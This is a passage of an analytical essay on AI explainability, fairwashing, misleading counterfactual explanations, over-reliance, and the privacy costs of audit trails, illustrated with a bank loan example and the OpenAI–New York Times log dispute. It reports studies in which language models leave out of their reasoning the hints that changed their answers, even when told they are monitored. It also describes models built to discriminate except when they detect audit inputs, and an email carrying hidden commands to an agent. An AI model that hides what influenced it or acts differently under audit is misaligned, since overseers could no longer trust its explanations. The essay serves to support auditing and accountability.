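The bank needs a separate method to explain its 800 trees, but many language models write out their own reasons. Researchers usually test these reasons by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether the hint appears in its reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how this research developed. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that planted suggestions, such as an answer attributed to an expert, could change models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25 per cent of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended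 to be longer, so a long explanation doesn't necessarily include everything that influenced the answer.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best, and a model's size did little to predict it. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

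| What the hint said | Share of reasoning that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data gave this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These rates are higher than Anthropic's, but they don't show that models became more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study and 39 per cent in Anthropic's, but Young used more explicit hints and a looser definition of mentioning them, and the developer may have updated the model between the studies. A second way of judging the same 10,276 cases gave an average of 82.6 per cent. The figures depend heavily on the test, but both studies found that models often leave out something that changed their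 answer.

A rough keyword search found some mention of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young interprets this as suppression, which may be too strong, because the instructions asked the models to select an option, not to list their influences. But if the developer hides the reasoning to protect a trade secret, a customer sees only the answer and will usually learn nothing about the hint.

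Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, brought the test closer to ordinary use. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on subjects such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, together with evidence of the user's own views. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails. It arrived either in the user's message or through a tool, as if the model had looked it up. They then measured two things: the share $F$ of answers that followed the user's preference, and the share $V$ of those answers whose reasoning recorded a decision to do so. The share of all answers that followed the preference without recording the decision is

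$$U = F(1 - V)$$

If half the answers follow the preference and 40 per cent of those record the decision, 30 per cent of all answers follow it without recording this. In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded the decision 8 to 77 percentage points less often when the preference came through a tool. It also did so less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap. A bank's mortgage chatbot would probably read a customer's file through a tool, so an inspector should not expect its reasoning to reveal everything in the file that shaped its advice.

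*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This is plausible, because no explanation mentions everything, and a hint may lead a model to an argument that then determines the answer. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) checked whether steps in the written reasoning affected the answer. Across 100 questions, at least one step did in 58 per cent of responses, but in only 15 per cent when the question included a planted cue. So in most of the cued responses, no single step seems to have determined the answer. Even without a cue, only 5 per cent of the steps made a difference. People can find such reasoning easy to follow and still learn little about why the model gave its answer.

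*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also give unfaithful explanations on ordinary questions, without artificially planted hints. One sign of this is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that call for opposite answers, and changes its argument to fit. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

### Making an unfair model look fair

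A company can also use explanations to mislead people deliberately. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) used the title word to mean giving people the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They started with a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The rates at which it made this prediction for men and women differed by 13 percentage points. They then searched for short lists of rules that copied the model's outputs but treated men and women more alike. The best list agreed with the model for 90.8 per cent of people and had a gap of 5.8 points. A dishonest company could present such a list to an auditor as an explanation of its model.

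Individual complaints were even easier to answer. The model had rejected 2,634 women in parts of the data where it treated men and women differently. For each of them, Aïvodji and colleagues found rules that reproduced her rejection and showed no unfairness among people like her. A follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), found that rules made for one group of complainants could also justify later decisions about other people and decisions made by other models.

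Auditors can look for signs of deceit by examining the people about whom the list and the model disagree. If most of them are women whom the model rejected and the list would accept, the list describes the treatment of men more accurately than that of women. But Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that the accuracy of an imperfect simplified copy will inevitably differ somewhat between groups, so the pattern doesn't prove deceit.

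*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) exposed a weakness in two popular explanation methods, which vary a person's details and rerun the model. The variations often describe unrealistic people, and software can learn to tell them from real ones. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated against real people but not against the artificial ones, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. One model judged German loan applicants by their sex alone, but was set up so that the explanations would point to the size of the loan payments relative to income. An applicant would therefore have received a letter very much like the one about debt payments.

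Rawal and colleagues have since developed a check that uses only real cases. It measures how well the facts named in an explanation predict the model's decisions about similar people. If sex predicts every decision and loan payments predict almost none, an explanation based on loan payments gets a poor score. The check detected this kind of manipulation every time, but that result covers only one known trick. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that fairwashing remains possible even when everyone can see a model's predictions, if auditors rely on post hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model.

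Auditors can also check outcomes, though. Counting loan approvals by sex would have immediately revealed the German model's bias, regardless of its explanations. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret because they may have innocent causes, and a single applicant doesn't have these figures. It is also unclear how common fairwashing is, since these papers show only that companies could do it.

### Choosing among true explanations

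A lender can mislead people without special software, because several counterfactual explanations are usually true at once. In an example from Hinns and colleagues, a lender tells a woman that she would have got her loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. She waits two years, gets a raise and gets the loan. The lender never tells her that she would also have got the loan if she had been a man. It had said that it preferred explanations that change as few facts as possible, so by its own rule it should have given her that one.

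Hinns and colleagues use this idea to define cherry-picking. Let $E(x)$ be the set of explanations that the lender's procedure can produce for applicant $x$, and let $u(x, e)$ be the score that its rule gives to explanation $e$. Leaving ties aside, the lender has cherry-picked $e$ if a better explanation was available:

$$\text{there is some } e' \in E(x) \text{ with } u(x, e') > u(x, e)$$

They then simulated a provider that secretly avoided any explanation involving sex, marital status or family relationship. An auditor who knew the model, the method and the stated rule found no discrepancies in the first ten explanations but eight in the first 100. A larger audit is much more likely to detect this kind of avoidance. If 8 per cent of explanations contain a discrepancy, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none is $0.92^n$, which is 43 per cent for ten explanations and less than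 2 per cent for 50.

Disclosing the rule for choosing explanations helps only if the lender chose that rule in advance. Otherwise, the lender could look at the available explanations, pick the one it liked, and then announce a respectable rule that favours it. Random variation can also hide cherry-picking. Many methods start their search at random, and in 25 of 100 comparisons the provider that avoided the sensitive facts scored better on the number of facts changed than the one that avoided nothing. Hinns and colleagues therefore prefer standard, reproducible procedures to trying to catch cherry-picking afterwards.

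The bank's choice of explanation can serve its interests even when it has no prejudice to hide. In *Explanation Hacking*, Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) criticise explanations designed to give people feasible steps towards a better result. Under the scoring table, for example, the applicant could have qualified by reducing her debt payments or by opening a savings account with the bank. A letter that mentions only the account is true, but it also advertises one of the bank's products. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists avoiding undesired applicants as another reason to pick one explanation over others. Advice to double one's income, for instance, would discourage most people.

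Such advice also directs the applicant's attention to what she should change and away from whether the bank's rule is reasonable. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would prefer explanations that aim to help people understand the decision. These would give her more to object to, but they would require a longer letter, and the bank would still choose what to include.

Advice that is accurate when a lender gives it can also be out of date by the time the applicant reapplies. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) points out that if many rejected applicants follow the same recommendation, their behaviour changes the data. When the lender retrains its model on the new data, the applicants who followed the recommendation may no longer qualify.

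### Do explanations help people notice wrong advice?

Even an explanation that accurately describes the model may persuade people to accept a wrong output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice from an AI system, and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Ideally, explanations would reduce both.

In a recent experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and a verdict from a language model, which was right 75 per cent of the time. Half of the participants also read the model's explanation. Separately, half saw what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, as well as its overall verdict. These were the results:

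| | Followed correct advice | Overruled wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| With separate verdicts | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow the advice when it was right, but no better at spotting when it was wrong. The share of wrong advice that people overruled fell slightly, from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, which could be chance. The fall was larger, and probably real, when the model gave two separate verdicts. The experimenters had set up the model to be no more accurate when its two verdicts agreed than when they conflicted, but participants treated agreement as a sign that the advice was right.

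People still made slightly more correct decisions overall with explanations, by about three percentage points, because most of the advice was good. Whether persuasion helps therefore depends on how often the adviser is right. If $a$ is the share of correct advice, the separate verdicts improved people's decisions as long as

$$4.9a > 6.1(1 - a), \quad \text{that is, if } a > 55\%$$

This calculation assumes that people would react the same way to a less accurate adviser. It suggests a problem for a bank that uses a reviewer to hear appeals. The bank's model may be right about 95 per cent of all applicants, but many of those who appeal know that something in their file is wrong. If the model is right in only half of the appealed cases, anything that makes the reviewer generally more willing to agree with it may do harm. In the break-even example, an explanation was valuable because it helped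 reviewers catch errors, but the used-car experiment found no sign that explanations helped people do this.

The participants were not professionals, but all four groups would have done better by following the model every time. Even those who saw both explanations and separate verdicts were right in only 66.9 per cent of cases. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They also cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further.

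Reviews of medical research are more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic performance with explanations, while four found no significant change. Some of these studies can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. In one, doctors' accuracy rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent with AI assistance that included explanations, but the assistance alone might have produced much of that gain. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes a better-designed experiment that mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at following the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. But the review found over-reliance too, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or doctors were short of time.

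Higher trust does not show that explanations work. In the medical imaging review, 24 of 33 assessments found that explanations increased doctors' trust or confidence, but this would be a bad result if it extended to wrong diagnoses. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) compared ways to present explanations and found that higher trust and a feeling of better understanding partly accounted for greater over-reliance. The argument that explanations help people trust a company therefore needs Cheon's condition that the trust be warranted.

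Explanations seem to help most when a wrong output comes with a visible flaw. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites work in which explanations of cause and effect helped people recognise unreliable advice, and notes that people question a decision more when its visual and written explanations conflict. Mishra and colleagues cite similar evidence about contradictions within one explanation, and research suggesting that reliance depends on whether people can verify a claim themselves. But in their own experiment, the model wrote short arguments for its verdicts, and a fluent argument for a wrong price may contain no contradiction. Making people think before they accept advice, for example by deciding for themselves first, reduces over-reliance but takes more effort.

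By this standard, the applicant is in a better position than the reviewer when the letter misstates her debts, but not when the model gives a real debt too much weight.

### What remains of the autonomy argument

According to the autonomy argument, explanations let people plan their lives and object to mistakes. The evidence doesn't refute this, but it supports a narrower demand, that explanations be accurate. Suppose a lender writes to an applicant that it refused her because of her debts, when only her address counted against her. She may spend two years paying off a loan and be refused again. Without an explanation, she would have known that the reason was unknown to her, and might have tried another lender. A plausible but false explanation can also discourage her from appealing, which leaves a wrong decision in place.

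Planning and objecting also require different things. To help her plan, the bank could promise to lend to her if her debt payments fall below €950 within a year and nothing else in her file gets worse. She could then rely on the advice in its letter even if the letter described the 800 trees badly or the bank had since retrained them. The promise would lead the bank to make some bad loans, but it would make the advice true for the purpose of planning. It would not help her object, because it wouldn't reveal whether her sex or her address had lowered her chances. To find that out, she needs a faithful account of the decision or somebody independent who can test the model for her.

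The bank can send her all four rows of the scoring table with her own points filled in. Because the table is the decision procedure, the bank cannot leave out an awkward reason, a clear advantage that may justify a small loss of accuracy. She would still need to ask why the bank chose those rows, and whether one of them stands in for something it is not allowed to use. The bank would also have to accept that she could show the whole table to the next applicant.

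## Can decisions be traced without putting people under surveillance?

An explanation reveals information only when the bank sends it, while an audit trail holds applicants' details from the start, even if they never complain and nobody ever investigates their refusals. If the bank kept less data, it would expose fewer people to snooping, theft and unwelcome reuse of their data, but an inspector might find that a crucial record was missing.

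Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) call this the traceability paradox in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*. To hold someone accountable for what an AI system did, an organisation may log who used it, when and how, put a hidden mark on each session, and save some of what people wrote. Each of these measures also puts people under surveillance. A medical agent that could make a fatal mistake needs an audit trail, but the trail may contain intimate facts about patients. A security agent that monitors the devices in a home also needs monitoring, and anyone who can see its records may use them for other purposes.

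The paper came out of a workshop in Valencia on 11–13 March 2026. After an opening talk that used an agent called OpenClaw as its example, thirty experts from universities, companies and governments wrote down ideas, discussed them in small groups and sorted them into themes. This is a good way to find out what informed people expect to go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often audit trails have harmed anyone. A different opening example might also have led to different worries.

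"Paradox" is also a little strong. The bank can record which version of its model it ran without recording anything about the applicant, and some tracing protects privacy. In 2014 the consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested data from more than 87 million Facebook profiles, although American regulators had already ordered Facebook to run a privacy programme and undergo outside audits. *Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment* (Liao, Thipireddy and Weitzner, 2025) attributes this partly to a lack of controls on data that left Facebook. It describes a protocol, OTRACE, designed to tell people who has their data, for what purpose, on what terms and who else is receiving it. The applicant could use something like it to see which companies had received the stranger's debt in her file. But OTRACE is still in development, and a list of everyone who holds a person's data could itself reveal that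 she uses a debt counsellor or a fertility clinic.

### What data protection law asks of a log

Four rules in the GDPR limit what the bank may do with its log. Data minimisation restricts what it may collect, and storage limitation restricts how long it may keep data in a form that identifies people. Purpose limitation prohibits reuse that is incompatible with the data's original purpose. People can also ask the bank to erase their data.

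Minimisation is hard to apply because nobody knows in advance what an inspector will ask. If the bank's stated purpose is to investigate anything that might go wrong, it can justify keeping almost every detail. The bank therefore has to name the questions it expects, such as whether the debts in the file were the applicant's own, and keep the data needed to answer them. Some questions require data that the lending decision did not. To test whether the model treats an ethnic minority worse, an auditor has to know or estimate which applicants belong to it, and the test is much harder if the bank never asked applicants their ethnicity.

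Storage limits are a problem because faults are often discovered late. Suppose the bank takes two years to find the branch that entered debts under the wrong names. If it has already deleted the applicants' details, it can't tell whom it wrongly refused.

Logged data are valuable, which makes reuse tempting. Tobias Berg and colleagues (2020) studied more than 250,000 purchases from a German online shop and found that traces such as a customer's device type, email provider and time of purchase predicted default about as well as a credit bureau's score. A bank that logs such details to investigate fraud therefore has a commercial reason to use them in its next model. It would first have to consider how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, what applicants could reasonably expect, and how the change might affect them.

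Exceptions to the right to erasure prevent some of the conflict. The bank can refuse to erase data that the law obliges it to keep or that it needs for a legal claim, so nobody can use the right to destroy evidence in a live dispute. But if one of the earlier borrowers gets his record removed from the training data, an inspector can no longer rebuild model 4.2 from exactly the same loans. The bank can note that it removed a record, but it can't show how that record affected the model.

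European law often requires both traceability and data minimisation of the same product. Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Kang (2025), in *A Mapping Analysis of Requirements Between the CRA and the GDPR*, compared the GDPR with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products. Both laws require traceability, minimisation and erasure. Ruohonen and colleagues think organisations should log even the erasure of personal data, so deleting someone's details on request would create a new record. They advise balancing minimisation against traceability but don't say where the balance lies.

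### The loan log, field by field

The balance is easier to find for each item than for the log as a whole. Suppose applicants have three years to sue over a refusal, and the bank replaces its model after four. It might treat the items like this:

| Item in the log | Who needs it | For which question | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and customer number | Complaints staff | Whose decision was this? | Three years, in a separate file |
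| Details the model received | The applicant, an inspector | Were the facts right? | Three years |
| Score, limit and result | The applicant, an inspector | Did the refusal follow from the score? | Three years with her name, longer without it |
| Model version and digest | An inspector | Which model scored her? | At least seven years |
| Name of the manager who approved the model | A regulator | Who answers for it? | Seven years |
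| Ethnicity, if she chose to state it | An outside auditor | Does the model treat groups alike? | Until the yearly test, then only totals |
| Internet address and type of device | Fraud staff | Did she apply herself? | 90 days, unless they suspect fraud |
| Bank statements | The applicant, complaints staff | Did the bank copy her figures correctly? | 60 days after it shows her the figures |

The seven years are the model's four years plus three more for the last people it refuses. These periods are invented, and a legal minimum could override them. For instance, if the AI Act's duty to keep logs for six months covered the device data, 90 days would be too short.

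Even so, the items kept longest mostly reveal little about the applicant. The model's version number identifies nobody, so the bank could keep it forever. Bank statements are among the most revealing items, since they may show where she shops and which doctor she pays. They can be used to check that the bank copied her figures correctly, but she can quickly confirm this herself if the bank asks. Asking takes staff time and some applicants won't reply, but it is better than storing everyone's statements for years in case of a copying error.

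The manager's name is also personal data, and it stays in the log longer than the applicant's. That seems fair, since the manager chose to exercise power over applicants and the log exists to identify who did. But this only justifies recording the approval, so the log should leave out the manager's other activity that day.

### Conversations that people thought they had deleted

A lawsuit in New York has raised these questions about a much larger log. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to build AI products, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence that it reproduced their articles, but OpenAI normally deletes a conversation within 30 days of a user's request.

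In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, declined to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI did not commit to doing either. In an *Order* of 13 May, Wang (2025) then told the company to preserve all output data it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

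According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order affected people who used the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or businesses whose contracts stop OpenAI from storing their data at all. Large organisations therefore kept their protection, but a person who had told ChatGPT about an illness and then deleted the conversation did not.

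District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their data because they may have been infringing copyright. The inference is plausible, and it is why deletion can damage an investigation. But most people who delete a conversation presumably have no infringement to hide from the New York Times.

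OpenAI and the news outlets agreed in October 2025 to end the general duty to preserve chats, with effect from 26 September. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reported that OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open these data, and that it would not give them to the Times "at this time".

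By then the dispute had moved on to who could read the conversations. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) that the users had no connection to the case. It had offered instead to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that might contain text from the Times. A Times spokesperson, quoted in Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*, replied that nobody's privacy was at risk, because OpenAI itself would anonymise the sample and a court order would protect it.

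Stein sided with the publishers on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that Wang had relied on three safeguards: a sample of 20 million conversations instead of tens of billions, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. It also reports that a targeted search wasn't enough because conversations without any of the publishers' text could still matter to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. For example, estimating how often ChatGPT copies articles requires counting the conversations in which it doesn't.

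Removing the identifying details proved difficult. OpenAI first delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called it "unusable", and the company produced a version with fewer redactions in January. Removing too little can leave people identifiable. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with numbers in place of their names. New York Times reporters identified one of them, a widow in Georgia named Thelma Arnold, from her searches. The ChatGPT sample is safer, because only the lawyers and their consultants may see it and a random sample will contain few conversations by any one person, but even a single conversation may identify someone if it includes a whole CV.

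The limit on volume didn't last. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) records that Wang also ordered it to give the 20 million conversations to the authors suing it. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered the release of another 88 million logs, from before OpenAI added a filter to stop its models from reproducing protected text. Each request may have been reasonable, but together they allowed more people to read more than five times as many conversations.

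OpenAI then used the sample as evidence. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises an October brief in which the company says its expert found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations. That is about one in 830,000, though at that rate ten billion conversations would contain some 12,000 cases. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample excluded temporary and deleted chats. It therefore left out the conversations OpenAI had kept against its users' wishes, and if infringers really are more likely to delete their chats, it will understate the copying.

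In a motion of 9 July, the publishers had already asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. They alleged that OpenAI had deleted billions of conversations, replaced more than 1.7 million of those the publishers had chosen, and concealed a searchable collection of 78 million conversations from which it had already removed identifying details (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI had told the court that this collection came from the same data as the sample. These are allegations, but they point to the general difficulty of telling from outside whether a company that invokes its users' privacy is protecting them or itself.

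The main case is still open. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported on 11 November that Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders and would soon consider whether training on copyrighted works is fair use.

Whatever Stein decides, the dispute has exposed a weakness in promises to delete data. OpenAI's 30-day rule held until a court wanted the data, and the best-protected businesses were those whose conversations OpenAI had never stored. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger of the University of Vermont said that companies that cared about privacy "wouldn't be collecting all this data to begin with". His criticism is fair when a company keeps data only because they might be useful one day, but it is too broad, since many people want to return to old conversations.

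### Agents that read other people's messages

The loan log mostly covers people who dealt with the bank, but an AI agent's trace may include information about anyone whose messages the agent reads. *From Agent Traces to Trust* lists what such traces can hold: instructions, search queries, retrieved documents, calls to other software and their results, items saved to memory, and messages to other agents.

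Suppose a bank employee asks an agent to collect the missing papers for a loan application. The agent searches the employee's mailbox for the applicant's name and finds a letter from her employer about her sick leave, an offer from her sister to guarantee the loan, and a message in which one of the employee's colleagues complains about their manager and mentions the applicant in passing. If the trace stores everything the agent read, it contains facts about all these people, and the colleague has no reason to suspect that the complaint is in a loan file.

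The bank can't just leave the content of messages out of the trace. An attacker can hide commands in an email, and an agent that reads it may carry them out. If this led the agent to send the applicant's papers to a stranger, an inspector would need to see the email. A trace that recorded only "read 14 messages, sent one" would show that something had gone wrong, but not why. The bank could compromise by storing a digest of each message in the trace and leaving the message itself in the mailbox. This would avoid a second copy, but the inspector would lose the evidence if the employee deleted the original.

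Other companies may also hold parts of the trace. Jenkins and colleagues point out that one agent may combine a model, software tools and data services from different suppliers, and that the logs a supervisor needs may belong to someone else. This harms accountability. It also makes it harder for the sister to get her offer erased, because she would have to find out which companies had a copy.

The trace also records what employees do. If the bank logs how long its managers take to review a model, it can rank them by speed. An agent's trace may also include every correction an employee made to the agent's draft. The bank could use those corrections to find the source of an error, but also to train a replacement for the employee. In Germany, works councils, which represent a company's employees, have a say in whether and how a company introduces technical systems that can monitor staff. They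 could insist that the bank use these records only to investigate decisions.

Such a rule needs enforcement because employees who don't trust it may resist record-keeping, as the survey in *Accountability Capture* suggested. Too much surveillance of staff can therefore make the records less informative about decisions.

### When a mark leads to a person

Developers put hidden marks or signed labels on AI-made pictures, sound and text so that others can recognise them. A mark that only identifies the content as machine-made needs only one bit and exposes nobody. A mark with $b$ bits can distinguish $2^b$ sources, so 33 bits can distinguish about 8.6 billion, enough to give everyone alive their own mark. The hidden session marks that Jenkins and colleagues mention can identify people if the developer also keeps a list of who opened each session.

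A list of who generated which image would help a bank that received a forged payslip, but a government could use the same list to find whoever made an insulting cartoon of a minister. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require hidden metadata that include the provider's name or code and a number for the content. The number need not identify anyone, but it can if the provider has recorded who requested the content. A provider may leave off the visible label at a user's request, but it must then keep information about that user for at least six months, so users who avoid the label give up some anonymity.

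A developer could avoid this problem by giving all its customers the same mark. Viewers could still learn that a picture was made by AI, but nobody could find the forger through the mark. A shared mark is probably the better choice for most pictures, because viewers usually need to know whether a picture is real and seldom need to know who asked for it.

### Keeping the evidence and exposing less

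Jenkins and colleagues list several methods for making audit trails less intrusive and propose a sensible test for them. Developers, regulators, courts and the people affected should each be able to answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information. The paper doesn't apply the test, but the refused loan can illustrate roughly how well each method would meet it.

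In a *layered audit trail*, the bank would publish totals, such as the share of applicants it refused. Auditors would see individual decisions under random reference numbers, and only the complaints office could link the numbers to names. This would suit auditors looking for patterns, but the records they see wouldn't be anonymous. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that 87 per cent of Americans had a unique combination of date of birth, sex and postcode, and Philippe Golle later put the figure at 63 per cent. A 34-year-old nurse in a small village won't be hard to find. The bank can replace ages and villages with broader groups, but then an auditor may miss a fault that affects only one village. Someone also has to keep the layers consistent and decide when an auditor may see a more detailed layer.

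*Role-based access* gives employees only the records that their jobs require, but it doesn't stop them from misusing that access. In 2019 the Dutch data protection authority fined the Haga hospital in The Hague €460,000, which a court later reduced to €350,000, after dozens of employees had looked at a celebrity's medical file without good reason. The hospital logged who opened files but didn't check those logs often enough. Checking them costs money and means watching the staff, though a list of who opened which file is much less intrusive than a recording of everything they did. Strict roles can also slow urgent work, so hospitals usually let doctors override them in an emergency. A court can also order that other people be given access to records, as happened with those of OpenAI's users.

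With *selective disclosure*, the bank could prove one fact without showing the rest of the file. If it calculates a separate digest for each field, it can show the inspector the applicant's debts and prove that they match the original log, while keeping her husband's debts and her address hidden. Zero-knowledge proofs, which are more advanced, could in principle prove that the model gave her 23 per cent without revealing any of her details. Liao and colleagues count them among the heavyweight tools that make systems costly and difficult to deploy. Selective disclosure works only if the inspector knows what to ask for. A bank that chooses which fields to show can leave out the awkward ones, and some questions, like the one about how often ChatGPT copies articles, can't be answered from a selection.

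*Retention limits* reduce the damage from every other failure, because nobody can steal or subpoena a record that no longer exists. Suppose 100,000 different people apply to the bank each year, and 1 per cent of them dispute the decision, all within six months:

| Rule for full details | People in the log at any time | What the bank can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all for ten years | 1,000,000 | Little, until ten years have passed |
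| Keep all for three years | 300,000 | Answer complaints after three years |
| Keep all for six months, then only disputed cases, up to ten years | 59,500 | Answer first complaints after six months, or warn everyone whom an old fault affected |

Under the third rule, the bank keeps 94 per cent fewer people's details than under the first. But the rule favours applicants who complain quickly, and people who don't know they have grounds to complain won't. If the bank discovered the branch's mistake after two years, it could compensate those who had complained, but it would have lost the details of nearly everyone else. It could at least announce the mistake and invite people to come forward.

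*Cryptographic integrity checks* show whether anyone has altered a log, but the ordinary hash chain makes erasure awkward, because checking a link requires the original record. The bank can avoid this by putting a digest of the record in the chain, after mixing the record with a long random number $s_k$, called a salt:

$$d_k = H(s_k \,\|\, r_k), \qquad h_k = H(h_{k-1} \,\|\, d_k)$$

To erase a record, the bank deletes $r_k$ and $s_k$ and keeps $d_k$. An inspector can still verify the rest of the chain. Without the salt, people can guess the record behind a digest. In 2014 New York City released data on about 173 million taxi trips, with hashed licence numbers. There were so few possible numbers that a software developer, Vijay Pandurangan, could hash them all and identify the drivers within hours. A secret salt of 128 random bits makes such guessing infeasible.

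The salt has to be deleted from the backups too. A bank could hide a bad decision by deleting the record and claiming that someone had requested erasure, so it needs to record who deleted what, and why. That record may itself include the name of the person who wanted to be forgotten. Using a reference number instead of a name would reduce the exposure, as long as an independent inspector could occasionally check that the requests were real.

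The same method would let the applicant keep the evidence herself. The bank could send her a copy of her record and the salt with its refusal, then delete its own copy after six months and keep only the digest. If she complained in the third year, she could produce the record, and the digest would prove that neither side had changed it. The bank would hold less data about her, and she could still contest the decision unless she lost her copy. Someone at home might also read it. If the bank discovered a fault affecting her, it would no longer know to warn her.

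## Are these conflicts new?

Long before they used machine learning, lenders had to decide what to tell rejected applicants and how long to keep their files. If the conflicts are old, the bank can copy methods that have worked before, but some of these may fail if AI has changed the conflicts.

### Values as tools

Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, give a reason to expect new values, and new values can bring new conflicts. They follow the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought of general values such as justice as tools. People develop them while dealing with particular problems and then try them out on later ones, rather as a scientist tries out a hypothesis. A new technology can create what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which people feel that something is wrong but can't yet say what. If their existing values don't help,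 they may reinterpret one or develop another. Van de Poel and Kudina distinguish three patterns:

- In *value dynamism*, people reinterpret a value for one situation. In 2013 Google promised wearers of Glass, its spectacles with a built-in camera, control over their own data. This did nothing for the people around them, who couldn't tell whether the wearer was filming. They turned to other ideas of privacy, such as the courtesy by which strangers in public ignore one another.
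- In *value adaptation*, the new interpretation spreads. The internet developed around the idea of remembering everything. Then a teacher lost a job over an old photograph with alcohol bottles, and people who had long since served their sentences found that a search for their names still led with the crime. After many such cases, a European court ruling in 2014 established a right to be forgotten.
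- In *value emergence*, people develop a value that isn't an adaptation of an older one. Sustainability became a widely shared value after a UN commission's report in 1987, because neither economic development nor conservation was enough by itself to deal with worldwide environmental damage.

The second and third examples have precedents, as van de Poel and Kudina acknowledge. A British law of 1974 already allowed people to disregard some criminal convictions after a period of rehabilitation, and the term "sustainability" goes back to German forestry in 1713. They also concede that the right to be forgotten might fit any of the three patterns. Whether a value counts as new therefore depends on how closely it must resemble an older one to be the same value, which their theory doesn't specify.

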